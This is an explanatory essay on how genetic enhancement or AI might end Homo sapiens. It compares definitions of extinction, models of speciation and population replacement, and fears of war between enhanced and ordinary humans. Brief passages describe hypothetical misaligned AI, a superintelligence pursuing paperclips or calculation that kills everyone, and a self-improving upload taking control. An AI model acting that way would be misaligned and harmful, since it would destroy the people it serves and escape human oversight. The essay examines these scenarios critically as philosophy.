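# How human enhancement or artificial intelligence could end the human species, and how these routes compare with other extinction risks

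## What would count as the end of the human species?

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Most writing on the subject deals with events that would kill everyone, such as an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Philosophers and technologists have added two less familiar possibilities. People might alter their bodies and genes so far that their descendants no longer belong to the species, or they might build artificial intelligence (AI) that kills or replaces them.

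*Homo sapiens* could end in a catastrophe that kills everyone and leaves nothing on Earth that resembles a person. It could also end without any killing, if parents chose genetic changes for their children over many generations until their descendants could no longer have a child with a person of today. Those descendants may still read our books. A biologist would say that the species had gone in both cases, but few people would say that the same thing had happened. A good part of the disagreement over enhancement and AI comes from using the phrase "human extinction" for both.

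Before the nineteenth century, almost nobody in the West believed that the human species could disappear. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, gives two reasons. According to the doctrine of the Great Chain of Being, a perfect God had made a complete creation, so no species could ever be lost. Christianity also taught that the world would end with eternal life for believers. Georges Cuvier and other naturalists discredited the Great Chain in the early 1800s, and Christian belief then declined among the educated. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in the late 1980s, bluntly advocated the further idea that something will follow us and that we should be glad of it. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, quotes his forecast that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and his description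 of himself as someone "who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century".

### The beings involved

Enhancement means using technology to raise a healthy person's abilities, as distinct from treating an illness. It is radical when it goes far beyond what any human can now do. Transhumanism is the movement that wants to use such technology to move humanity on to better forms of existence. Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022), sets out the stages that its writers have in mind. A transhuman is a transitional human, still close to the species but ahead of it in thinking, physical ability, health and lifespan. A posthuman is a being descended from or made out of humans whose abilities greatly exceed the human range, and who might not age or catch most human diseases. (Some scholars in the humanities use "posthuman"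 for a condition that people are already in. That is a different subject.)

A successor is any being, biological or artificial, that takes humanity's place. It need not be wise, friendly or even conscious, and it may have killed the humans it replaced.

### Where a species stops

Biologists and philosophers of biology still disagree about what a species is. Rueda notes that most accounts share three elements: common ancestry, a similar genome and the potential to interbreed. The "biological" species concept emphasizes the last of these and separates species by reproductive isolation, meaning that two populations no longer form one breeding community. The "ecological" concept separates them by niche, the way each survives in its environment.

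These tests often agree for ordinary animals, but they could give conflicting results for altered humans. Gene-edited posthumans would still share our ancestry, however strange they became, but inserting genes from other animals would make their genomes less similar to ours. People who lived permanently in orbit might count as a new species by niche and still be able to have children with people from Earth. Rueda stresses the sharpest test, which is that speciation, the formation of a new species, has happened once humans and posthumans cannot produce viable offspring together.

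The interbreeding test needs two populations alive at the same time. If all humans change together, nobody can run the test, because each generation could have bred with the one before, and the ancestors it could not have bred with are long dead. When a species evolves into another this way, without its line dying out, biologists call it phyletic extinction. The date of the extinction and the last member of the species can only be set by convention.

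Machines are a simpler case. Biologically, an AI is not human, because it has no human ancestors, no genome and no mates. The same is true of an upload, a program made by copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the program carries on the mind. If everyone uploaded and no bodies remained, *Homo sapiens* would be biologically extinct, just as if an asteroid had killed everyone.

### Terminal, final and normative extinction

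Torres counts at least six kinds of human extinction and uses three to analyse the debate about AI. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns. Final extinction also requires that it leave no successors. In normative extinction there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have. The usual example is consciousness, the capacity for experience. Torres imagines a world exactly like ours in which people write poetry and go to bars but feel nothing. Many of the thinkers Torres discusses would call that world worthless.

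These categories overlap. Every final extinction is also terminal, and so is every normative one, because the successors have replaced a species that has disappeared. A terminal extinction can also be neither final nor normative, if *Homo sapiens* disappears for good but leaves successors with every quality anyone could want in them. Torres's article has no separate name for this outcome, which is the one transhumanists hope for and their critics object to most. The genetic future described at the start would be an example if its inhabitants lived well.

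The labels can sound odd when applied to AI. Suppose someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making paperclips, and it kills everyone because human bodies contain usable atoms. This is the stock example of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Torres classes the event as terminal but not final, because the AI survives as humanity's successor. The extinction is also normative, since a universe of paperclips holds nothing of value.

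Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would kill about 8 billion people, and it would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether that absence is bad in itself. Slow genetic change illustrates the distinction clearly, because it could end the species without anyone dying early.

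### Who belongs to humanity

In the narrow sense, "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*. The broad sense also includes our successors, even wholly non-biological ones. Some writers who use the broad sense count any successor, while others require particular properties. Torres, for example, cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill for the condition that successors must have a moral status comparable to ours, meaning roughly that their interests count as much as a human's.

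In the broad sense, the species could vanish within a few generations without human extinction. Two people who say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite things, and Torres is right that saying so means little until the speaker explains which sense they mean.

Torres applies this criticism to a May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Torres argues that people who hold the worldview behind such statements care about final and normative extinction but are indifferent to terminal extinction. This claim goes further than the evidence. Torres is a committed critic of transhumanism and of longtermism (the view that the far future has overwhelming moral importance), relies on quotations from a small number of writers, and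 grants that not every signatory shares their outlook. People on the other side also use the term "extinction" less uniformly than Torres implies. *Human extinction*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, defines it narrowly as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. The ambiguity hardly matters if an AI kills everyone and goes on to make paperclips, because people who hold either view would count that as a disaster. They disagree about cases in which humanity is replaced and the replacement goes well.

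In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns doubts that the narrow sense of the word captures what people care about. She tests it with three cases in which the species survives. In the first, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, which ends complex language, art and science. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, such as under a totalitarian world government. She suspects that most people would deny that humanity had survived in any of these cases. If so, "humanity" covers abilities, achievements and flourishing as well as living bodies.

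If "humanity" meant only reason, culture and flourishing, however, machines that had them would be humanity too, and no human being would need to exist. Finneron-Burns's definition also requires human bodies, so replacement by uploads or AI would end humanity even if the machines could do everything we can. To explain why bodies should matter, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may matter to us which kind of being composes music, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos.

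Extinction is normally permanent, but under this definition it could presumably be reversed. Humanity would already be extinct in a world of 8 billion wretched people living under a tyranny, and would stop being extinct if they overthrew the government. It seems more natural to say that humanity survives in such a world but has lost most of what made it valuable, a reading she considers when she discusses the philosopher Johann Frick.

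### Existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat that, if it came about, would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition does not mention the human species. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) keeps both parts but, according to *Extinction of the human species*, specifies that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for desirable future development. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, defines an existential risk more briefly as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either extinction or the permanent loss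 of most of that potential.

By Bostrom's definition, a world of flourishing posthumans with no *Homo sapiens* in it has not suffered a catastrophe. Intelligent life that began on Earth has not died out, because the posthumans are intelligent and their line began on Earth. Nothing has curtailed its potential either, because Bostrom counts becoming posthuman as a large part of that potential. He accepts this result. In a 2013 passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he writes that if our species changed until it could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". Ord reaches a similar conclusion because he defines "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

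The same wording also implies that, if the potential includes posthuman life, a long, peaceful future in which people simply remain as they are would be an existential catastrophe, because most of that potential would be lost. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that definitions of this kind make posthuman futures obligatory rather than merely possible. That is a fair reading of the wording, but a reader who does not already think posthuman life is the greater good has no reason to accept this result. The chapter also objects that Bostrom sets the threshold so high that genocides do not count as existential. His 2002 paper partly answers this, since it defines the category by scope and permanence and says plainly that a disaster from which humanity could recover may still be very serious.

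### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four classes, and AI and enhancement turn up in different ones depending on how things go wrong.

A **bang** is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. Examples include nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroids and badly programmed superintelligence, which is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking and has the wrong goals. Bostrom places badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a tentative ranking of bangs by probability. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the questioner in the process. This case fits the category awkwardly because the machine is itself intelligent and comes from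 Earth. Unless "life" excludes machines, Earth-originating intelligent life has not gone extinct, and under his definition the case has to count as a loss of potential instead.

In a **crunch**, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, so enhancement is relevant to this class mainly because it fails to happen. A world government might halt technological progress, or the technical obstacles might be too great. Bostrom also lists natural selection against intelligence but largely dismisses it, because human evolution is so slow that genetic engineering or something else would make it irrelevant first.

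A **shriek** is a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Flawed superintelligence is again one possible cause, if a machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Another is the enhancement of a single person. Someone uploads their mind to a computer, where it runs faster than a brain, acquires more hardware and becomes clever enough to improve its own design. Each improved version is better at designing the next. If this happens quickly, that one mind pulls far ahead of everyone else and can prevent others from uploading, and the posthuman world then follows its selfish preferences. Bostrom admits that nobody can identify shrieks without first deciding what is desirable. He even considers a standard on which a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost everyone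 now alive would have died by then.

In a **whimper**, which is slower, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves until the things we value have vanished or nearly vanished. Bostrom supports this with what he calls a suggestive narrative, not a proof. Biological evolution in humans is slow because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly and rewrite themselves at will, so selection among them could work fast. Any that devoted resources to unproductive "hobbies" would fall behind those that devoted everything to competing. With nearly perfect property rights, the hobbyists would keep what they had while their share of the total shrank; without such rights, they might die out. The winning activities need not involve any consciousness. Societies could tax the single-minded to protect the rest, but a society that refused to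 do so would outcompete the others. Bostrom therefore thinks the remedy may require a "singleton", one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Without one, the process could end in normative extinction even if no attack or accident occurred.

### Five cases

The table shows how these definitions apply to five futures. *Homo sapiens* is permanently gone in each, so all five are terminal extinctions and end humanity in the narrow sense.

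| Case | Kind of extinction besides terminal | Humanity in the broad sense | Finneron-Burns's definition | Existential catastrophe for Bostrom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Final | Ends | Humanity ends | Yes, a bang |
| An unconscious AI kills everyone and carries on | Normative | Ends if successors must be conscious; continues if any successor will do | Humanity ends | Yes; he lists it as a bang |
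| Humans dwindle away and conscious AIs with good lives take over | None | Continues | Humanity ends | No, unless their world realises little of what was possible, which makes it a shriek |
| Slow genetic change produces a new species that lives well | Phyletic | Continues | Unclear: are the new bodies human? | No |
| Everyone uploads and no bodies remain | None if the uploads are conscious; normative if they are not | Continues if the uploads are conscious | Humanity ends | No, if the uploads flourish |

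Everyone agrees that the asteroid case would count as the end of the human species. Almost everyone agrees about the unconscious AI too, except those prepared to call any successor human. People disagree about the other three rows, partly because they differ on whether replacement by something better would be bad.

The genetic row shows a gap in Finneron-Burns's definition. She uses "humans" for members of *Homo sapiens*, which would make the new species non-human, but she also mentions the wider scientific usage that covers the whole genus *Homo*. Her appeal to kinship does not obviously exclude descendants who cannot interbreed with *Homo sapiens*, since great-great-grandchildren with edited genes would still be family in a way that AI systems would not.

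The two AI rows are also hard to distinguish because, aside from how the humans disappeared, the difference that matters is whether the machines are conscious. In principle, two machine civilisations could behave identically while only one had experiences. On most broad definitions, the conscious civilisation would be a continuation of humanity, while replacement by the other would be as great a loss as extinction by the asteroid. The uploading row also depends on whether the uploads are conscious, which is a separate question from whether an upload would be the same person as the one copied. A biologist could confirm the end of *Homo sapiens* by looking for survivors, but no similar search would show whether humanity in the broad sense had continued.

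## Could genetic enhancement turn humanity into another species?

A genetic change can alter the species only if parents pass it on. Gene therapy changes some of a child's or adult's cells, and the patient's children normally do not inherit the change. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes an embryo so early that every cell of the future person carries the new DNA, including the cells that will make sperm or eggs. The tool most often proposed is CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular system that finds and cuts a chosen stretch of DNA, letting scientists delete, replace or insert genes.

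Rueda argues that repeated use of this technique could end *Homo sapiens*. Parents would edit healthy embryos to improve them, and those children would pass on the edits and add new ones for their own children. The enhanced and unenhanced genomes would grow apart until a human and a posthuman could no longer have viable children together. There would then be two species, and ours would end if the unenhanced line died out. Rueda thinks humans and posthumans might well coexist instead, and he places the whole process in the very long-term future.

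The barrier to breeding is the step that needs the most support, and it gets very little. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, complains that Rueda never shows that editing could take a population that far. She uses Neanderthals as a benchmark for her own estimate. Any two living people differ at about 3 million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, or one in every thousand. A human and a Neanderthal would differ at about three in every thousand. She sets a lower threshold of two in every thousand, or 6 million letters. Since two people already differ at 3 million, editing would have to supply roughly 3 million more. A clinic that made a hundred new edits in every generation would need 30,000 generations, or about 750,000 years.

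The number of DNA letters that differ between two groups is a poor guide to whether they can interbreed, though. Neanderthals and modern humans interbred about 100,000 years ago and again about 50,000 years ago, and all non-African populations still carry some Neanderthal DNA. But a few changes in the right place can stop two groups from interbreeding altogether, as Kornienko accepts. Her figure makes it very unlikely that enhanced people would become a new species through the number of their edits alone, but it does not rule out that a few edits could prevent them from interbreeding with other people.

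Genetic enhancement might also give people posthuman abilities while leaving them *Homo sapiens* by every biological test. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, modelled the effects of editing several gene variants at once, using only variants that some people already carry. In the model, five edits lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by about five standard deviations, far outside the normal range. They think it conceivable that similar editing could one day produce large changes in height or intelligence.

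### One changing population, or two

In the first route, called phyletic, everyone changes together, so no barrier is needed between people who are alive at the same time. Kornienko's main argument, that enhanced and ordinary people would not stay apart, does not rule out this route. Mixing would even help, because intermarriage would spread edited genes to families that had never visited a clinic. But the change would take a very long time, and generations of parents would have to keep altering the genome enough for the differences to add up. Sperm frozen in our own century might one day be used to test whether the distant generations could interbreed.

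In the better-known scenario, humanity splits into two species. The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver described it in his book *Remaking Eden*. *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998) sets it in the United States in 2350. A tenth of Americans are "GenRich", a hereditary class who carry laboratory-made genes and control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. The rest are "Naturals", who do low-paid work and send their children to poor state schools. A few people still marry between classes, but GenRich parents press their children not to dilute their expensive genetic inheritance. Then a survey of mixed couples finds that 90 per cent are infertile. Scientists in the scenario predict that by the end of the third millennium the classes will be separate species, with no more romantic interest in each other than humans now have in chimpanzees.

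That leaves about a thousand years, or 40 generations, for a new species to form. Silver's best evidence for such speed is the dog. He writes that people turned the grey wolf into poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations. Breeding greatly changed dogs' bodies and behaviour, but it did not produce a new species, because poodles and St Bernards can still have puppies together. Breeders also controlled dogs' mating more strictly than any society has controlled marriage. Silver's timetable for the science was too fast as well. He expected biologists to decipher the function of every human gene by about 2028, but Visscher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that geneticists had confidently identified very few of the variants that cause common diseases.

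New species normally form when geography keeps populations apart for a long time. The separated groups slowly diverge until they can no longer produce fertile hybrids if they meet again, according to *Hybrid speciation might be rare* (2016), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True. GenRich and Naturals live in the same country, so something else would have to keep them apart.

In Silver's story the infertility is an accident, which is possible in principle. Clinics would test a new gene alongside the other genes that enhanced people carry, but it might work badly with an older version that only the unenhanced still have. Visscher and colleagues warn that the effect of an edit can depend on the rest of the genome, and that researchers might miss a harmful combination if it is rare. But they also report that most human genetic variation seems to be additive, meaning that each variant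 has roughly the same effect whatever the others are. An accidental clash severe enough to make nine in ten couples infertile therefore seems unlikely.

Someone could also build a reproductive barrier on purpose, and Kornienko lists several ways to do it. An engineer could alter the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other, or rearrange the chromosomes so that a mixed embryo could not divide properly. Another method would change the DNA of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, so that it no longer worked with an ordinary person's genes. Researchers have already pursued the general idea in other organisms. climatechange.ie's *New way to prevent genetically engineered and unaltered organisms from producing offspring* describes "synthetic incompatibility", a technique meant to keep altered genes from escaping into the wild.

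The motive for engineering a genetic barrier to interbreeding is obvious in crops or insects, but a parent has little reason to want one, since the child would face health risks and have far fewer possible partners, with no benefit in return. Kornienko expects governments to ban such changes as a form of involuntary sterilisation, and concludes that only a totalitarian state in control of reproduction could create a separate species. She adds that enhanced people would not form one genetic group, because some parents would want musicians and others athletes. This second point is weaker than it looks, because a barrier needs only one shared incompatibility, and Silver's GenRich share a core of synthetic genes even though they also come in many types.

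People's choice of partners might help split humanity into two species. Kornienko cites Galápagos finches that became a separate breeding group within two generations. Hybrids of local and immigrant birds had unusually large beaks, failed to attract local mates and bred only with each other. She grants that enhanced people might find the unenhanced just as unappealing, but thinks some would probably still marry outside their group.

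### How much mixing would prevent a split?

Gene flow, the movement of genes between populations, reduces the differences in how common each gene variant is from one population to another. F_ST is a standard measure of these differences. For a given variant, it is the variance of the variant's frequency across populations divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average frequency. It is 0 when every population has the same frequency and 1 when each population has either only that variant or none of it.

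In 1931 the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how F_ST should depend on migration:

F_ST ≈ 1 / (4Nm + 1)

Here N is the size of each population and m is the fraction of it that arrives from elsewhere in each generation, so Nm is the number of newcomers who breed. One newcomer per generation gives an F_ST of 1/5, or 0.2, and ten give 1/41, or about 0.02. For a variant with an average frequency of 50 per cent, an F_ST of 0.2 corresponds to frequencies of about 28 and 72 per cent in two populations, and an F_ST of 0.02 corresponds to about 42 and 58 per cent.

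One newcomer has the same effect in a large population as in a small one, because random changes in gene frequency, known as genetic drift, are slower in a large population and a lower rate of migration can cancel them. Suppose 80 million people are enhanced and one in a hundred of the parents in each generation comes from outside. Those 800,000 newcomers would reduce F_ST to about 0.0000003. If 90 per cent of the mixed couples were infertile, as in Silver's story, 80,000 newcomers would still contribute genes and F_ST would still be practically zero. On these numbers, a split would require almost total separation.

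Wright's formula comes from a highly simplified model. *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration* (Whitlock and McCauley, 1999) lists the model's assumptions. There are infinitely many populations, all of the same constant size, and each sends the same fraction of its members into a common pool that redistributes them at random. There is no natural selection or mutation, no population dies out, and migration and drift have had time to reach a balance. Enhanced and unenhanced people would break nearly all of these conditions. There would be two groups of unequal size, one of them perhaps growing fast, and enhancement would change genes deliberately, whereas drift is random.

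Some of these failures make a split easier than the formula implies. *Intergenic DNA sequences from the human X chromosome* notes that two groups which have recently split from a common ancestor can keep diverging slowly even with more than three newcomers per generation. *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* shows that, where selection favours different genes in different places, F_ST depends on both how many newcomers arrive and how many descendants they leave in the long run. If the children of mixed couples were sickly or had trouble finding partners, gene flow would be weaker than the number of mixed marriages suggests. Gene flow also cannot erase a genetic difference that parents restore at the clinic in every generation.

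Genetic drift alone would not turn two large, separated groups into different species on any timescale that matters here, so editing or strong selection would have to do it. Whitlock and McCauley give the number of generations that F_ST takes to move halfway to its new balance as ln(1/2) / ln[(1 − m)²(1 − 1/(2N))]. For 80 million enhanced people who never exchange genes with anyone else, this is about 111 million generations, or 2.8 billion years. Even for 80,000 people, it is almost 3 million years.

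### How the unenhanced could disappear

Suppose the reproductive barrier does exist, so that enhanced people never have children with anyone else. Suppose also that they start as 1 per cent of a world population that stays at 8 billion, and increase 1.5 times as fast per generation as the unenhanced. At first, an enhanced family would have three surviving children for every two in an unenhanced one.

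There are 99 unenhanced people for every enhanced person at the start, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.5 in each generation. After *t* generations, fewer than one unenhanced person remains if 1.5^*t* exceeds 99 × 8 billion, or 792 billion. Taking logarithms, *t* is 27.4 / 0.405, or 67.6. The last unenhanced person therefore disappears after about 68 generations, or roughly 1,700 years at 25 years each, without anyone having to be killed. The physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Kornienko quotes, feared something similar when he wrote that unimproved humans would presumably "die out, or become unimportant".

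The answer depends heavily on the growth ratio.

| Growth of the enhanced relative to the unenhanced, per generation | Enhanced people become the majority | Last unenhanced person disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 462 generations (about 11,600 years) | 2,754 generations (about 69,000 years) |
| 1.1 | 49 generations (about 1,200 years) | 288 generations (7,200 years) |
| 1.25 | 21 generations (about 500 years) | 123 generations (about 3,100 years) |
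| 1.5 | 12 generations (300 years) | 68 generations (1,700 years) |
| 2 | 7 generations (175 years) | 40 generations (1,000 years) |
| 3 | 5 generations (125 years) | 25 generations (625 years) |

The starting share matters much less. If enhanced people began at 0.1 per cent of the population, the 1.5 case would take only about six generations longer.

The ratio may not be above 1. Smarter or healthier people do not necessarily have more children, and Visscher and colleagues found in a separate model that very large changes to a trait could substantially reduce survival or fertility. At a ratio of 0.9, enhanced people would be the ones to die out, after about 173 generations.

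The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the world's total population is fixed. If the enhanced multiplied while the unenhanced held steady at 7.92 billion, the unenhanced would become an ever smaller share of humanity but never disappear. They would disappear only if their numbers fell, either because they had too few children or because their children were enhanced. The second seems more likely. If the unenhanced had just enough children to replace themselves, and a third of the children in each generation received the full set of enhancements, the unenhanced line would end in about 57 generations, even with no difference in family size between the two groups.

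The least realistic assumption in all these calculations is that the unenhanced are one average group. A community that rejected editing on principle, kept its children as members and had slightly more than two per couple would grow while the population around it declined. The fate of *Homo sapiens* would then depend on that community, which the averages would not capture.

### What clinics and companies can do now

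Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already have their embryos given polygenic scores and pick the one with the best result. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate someone's risk of a disease or their likely level of a trait. A girl called Aurea was the first child born after this kind of screening.

Embryo selection produces small gains for most traits. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to move a trait by one standard deviation. Selection does better where one variant has a large effect. Screening for APOE ε4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, could lower the lifetime risk from 5 per cent to 3.2 per cent. These figures are predictions, because Aurea was born after 2018 and nobody can yet have measured what screening does to a disease of old age. Selection adds nothing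 new to the gene pool, because it only picks from combinations that the parents could have produced without it.

Editing would be far more powerful if it worked. In the model by Visscher and colleagues, ten edits cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent, and of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The risk of major depression fell only from 15 to 9 per cent. The model assumes that the variants linked with a disease cause it, which is often unknown. If the two most important of the ten edits for heart disease targeted the wrong variants, the predicted 32-fold reduction in risk would fall to less than tenfold. Editing tools also make unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. Visscher and colleagues guess that editing tens or hundreds of disease variants in an embryo may be technically possible in about 30 years, but call its practicality highly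 uncertain. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a comment in the same issue of *Nature*, is blunter and describes considerable risks for uncertain benefits.

Three American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to work towards gene-edited babies. Cybertechmag (2025) reported that one of them, Bootstrap Bio, was interested in enhancing intelligence, and that none of the three had significant staff or facilities. Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, noted that the other two, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had not named the diseases they meant to target.

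Two of the three companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have closed, partly because of money trouble and internal conflict, according to a 2026 report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of heritable editing. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics had operated for about four months, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, though one of its founders planned to start another company. Preventive remained, with about $30 million. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, has estimated that editing an embryo would cost only about $5,000, but the company says it is doing preclinical research on severe inherited disease, which is far from a programme to create posthumans.

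Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* reports that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit making genetically modified children. US rules block the clinical use of edited embryos, according to Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*. But a determined researcher can ignore such limits, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed in 2018 when he announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and his experiment led to calls for an international moratorium on heritable editing, according to BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes*.

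### Would it count, and would it matter?

Heritable editing requires IVF, because the embryo has to be accessible outside the body. Families that add new enhancements in each generation will therefore already be using fertility clinics, and mixed couples could use them too. If their sperm and eggs failed to recognise each other, a technician could inject the sperm directly into the egg. Mismatched chromosomes would be much harder to deal with, but a society able to rewrite genomes so thoroughly might be able to repair or bypass them. Enhanced and unenhanced people could then have children together even if they couldn't conceive naturally, which is a good reason to doubt that infertility would permanently end gene flow between them. This depends on clinics staying open and couples wanting children together, so a long collapse of technology could stop the two groups from interbreeding.

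Another objection is that some people would always refuse enhancement. This is a serious problem for the phyletic route, and the need for IVF makes it worse. Visscher and colleagues think it unlikely that a large proportion of any generation will come from edited embryos. If 1 per cent of people had their cholesterol lowered by five standard deviations, the population average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. But in one international survey they cite, 64 per cent of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. Governments might also relax their rules for fear that rivals would get ahead. And not everyone would need to take part, since edited genes can spread by ordinary reproduction if their carriers leave more descendants. Refusal protects *Homo sapiens* only if the people who refuse also marry among themselves, and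 that separation would make a split into two species more likely.

The boundary between species is also vague. Biologists class Neanderthals as a separate species even though our ancestors had children with them. Definitions can produce absurd results too. According to a book from Joseph Henry Press, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky counted being on the far side of a mountain as a barrier between species, so his definition would make people on different continents before the age of ships different species. The start and end of a gradual change can still differ, just as a child differs from an adult although no single day marks the start of adulthood.

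Finally, the species will change even without embryo editing. Rueda quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that the only reliable prediction about evolution is that "all species go extinct eventually". But deliberate change could be much faster. Humans and Neanderthals could still have fertile children when they last interbred, after something like 450,000 years apart. Kornienko's self-described "wild guess" is that a deliberate programme could separate two human populations in a thousand years, which would be hundreds of times faster. People could therefore still have reason to avoid or hasten such a change in the next thousand years, even if it is inevitable within a million.

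Editing could even slow the natural process if people used it to keep the genome as it is. Visscher and colleagues suggest one possible rule, to allow only combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people. They estimate that about one person in two billion carries ten particular variants that protect against Alzheimer's, so a few such people may be alive today. Under that rule, parents could give their children these ten variants, and the children would still be *Homo sapiens*.

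## Would enhancement make humans more or less likely to be killed off?

Enhanced people could replace everyone else over many centuries without killing anybody, but several lawyers and philosophers expect something faster and more violent. Some fear a war between enhanced and unenhanced people. Others fear that cleverer people would find it easier to make weapons that kill everyone. A few writers think that humanity is already likely to destroy itself and that enhancement could prevent this.

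### A war between two species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one that carries deliberate heritable changes. Much of their case is about the safety and welfare of the children. They also make an argument about the species as a whole, which they thought had received too little attention.

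Annas and colleagues expect that scientists who can clone people will then try to make "better" children. If the attempt succeeds, a new species or subspecies will emerge. Its members will probably look down on ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans may see the threat coming and kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues therefore describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. They dismiss the hope that everyone would get the improvements together, because fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to modern medical care when they wrote.

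Annas and colleagues also fear that a new species would undermine the legal basis for equal rights. The treaties that followed the Second World War give everyone the same rights because everyone is human. They cite the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose book *Our Posthuman Future* appeared the same year, as one of those who had written about such a species.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, rejects the idea that dignity depends on species. *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*, a critical post from the religious magazine First Things, quotes the central passage, in which Bostrom writes that a being's dignity lies in what it is and what it could become, so its pedigree is irrelevant. He concludes that posthumans could have dignity without humans losing any, and adds that accepting this would remove a double standard from moral thinking. His argument is a good answer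 to the claim that equal rights need a shared species. It does much less to show that humans and posthumans would respect each other's rights, since the victims of past genocides had full human dignity too.

Existing laws are a better reason for hope, because every country contains people of very different strength and intelligence, and the law against murder protects the weak without making them stronger. That protection would fail if the enhanced controlled the courts and the army. Silver's GenRich, who already run the economy and the media in his story, would be well placed to take over both.

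Annas (2000), in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality and Other Millennial Myths*, concludes that a "better" species could bring genocide on a worse scale. He points to the Crusades and to the habit, throughout the last millennium, of calling enemies subhuman to justify killing them. But the Crusaders and their victims belonged to the same species, as did the killers and the dead in Rwanda in the 1990s, so people who want to commit genocide do not need a new species as an excuse. If Annas is right about human behaviour, a hereditary class with expensive genetic enhancements would be dangerous even if its members could still have children with everyone else.

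Neanderthals are the closest precedent for two human species living side by side. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and Kornienko reports that there is no substantial evidence of mass violence against them. Researchers still debate the causes, but the evidence points to a changing climate, competition with *Homo sapiens* for resources, and interbreeding. This suggests that a species can die out partly because of its neighbours without being massacred. The precedent is a poor guide to a future conflict, because neither side had weapons that could reach everyone.

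Fear could still start a war that neither side wanted. Suppose each side cares only about surviving. If it waits, the other side attacks and destroys it with probability p. If it strikes first, it survives with probability s. Striking first is the better choice when s is greater than 1 − p, the chance of surviving by waiting. Suppose, using invented figures, that striking first gives ordinary humans a 20 per cent chance of survival and posthumans a 95 per cent chance. Ordinary humans would strike only if they put the risk from waiting above 80 per cent, while posthumans would strike if they put it above 5 per cent. The stronger side would therefore start a war over a much smaller perceived threat, although this calculation leaves out conscience, trade and most of the other things that stop strong countries from destroying weak ones.

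Most of these wars would not end *Homo sapiens*. If ordinary humans struck first and won, the new species would disappear. If posthumans enslaved ordinary humans, that would be appalling, but they would have a reason to keep their slaves alive. *Homo sapiens* would end only if posthumans hunted down every unenhanced person on Earth, or if the weapons killed both sides. In the early generations, the enhanced would also be a small minority who depended on everyone else for food and electricity. I therefore see the argument as a serious warning about oppression and mass killing, but a much weaker one about extinction.

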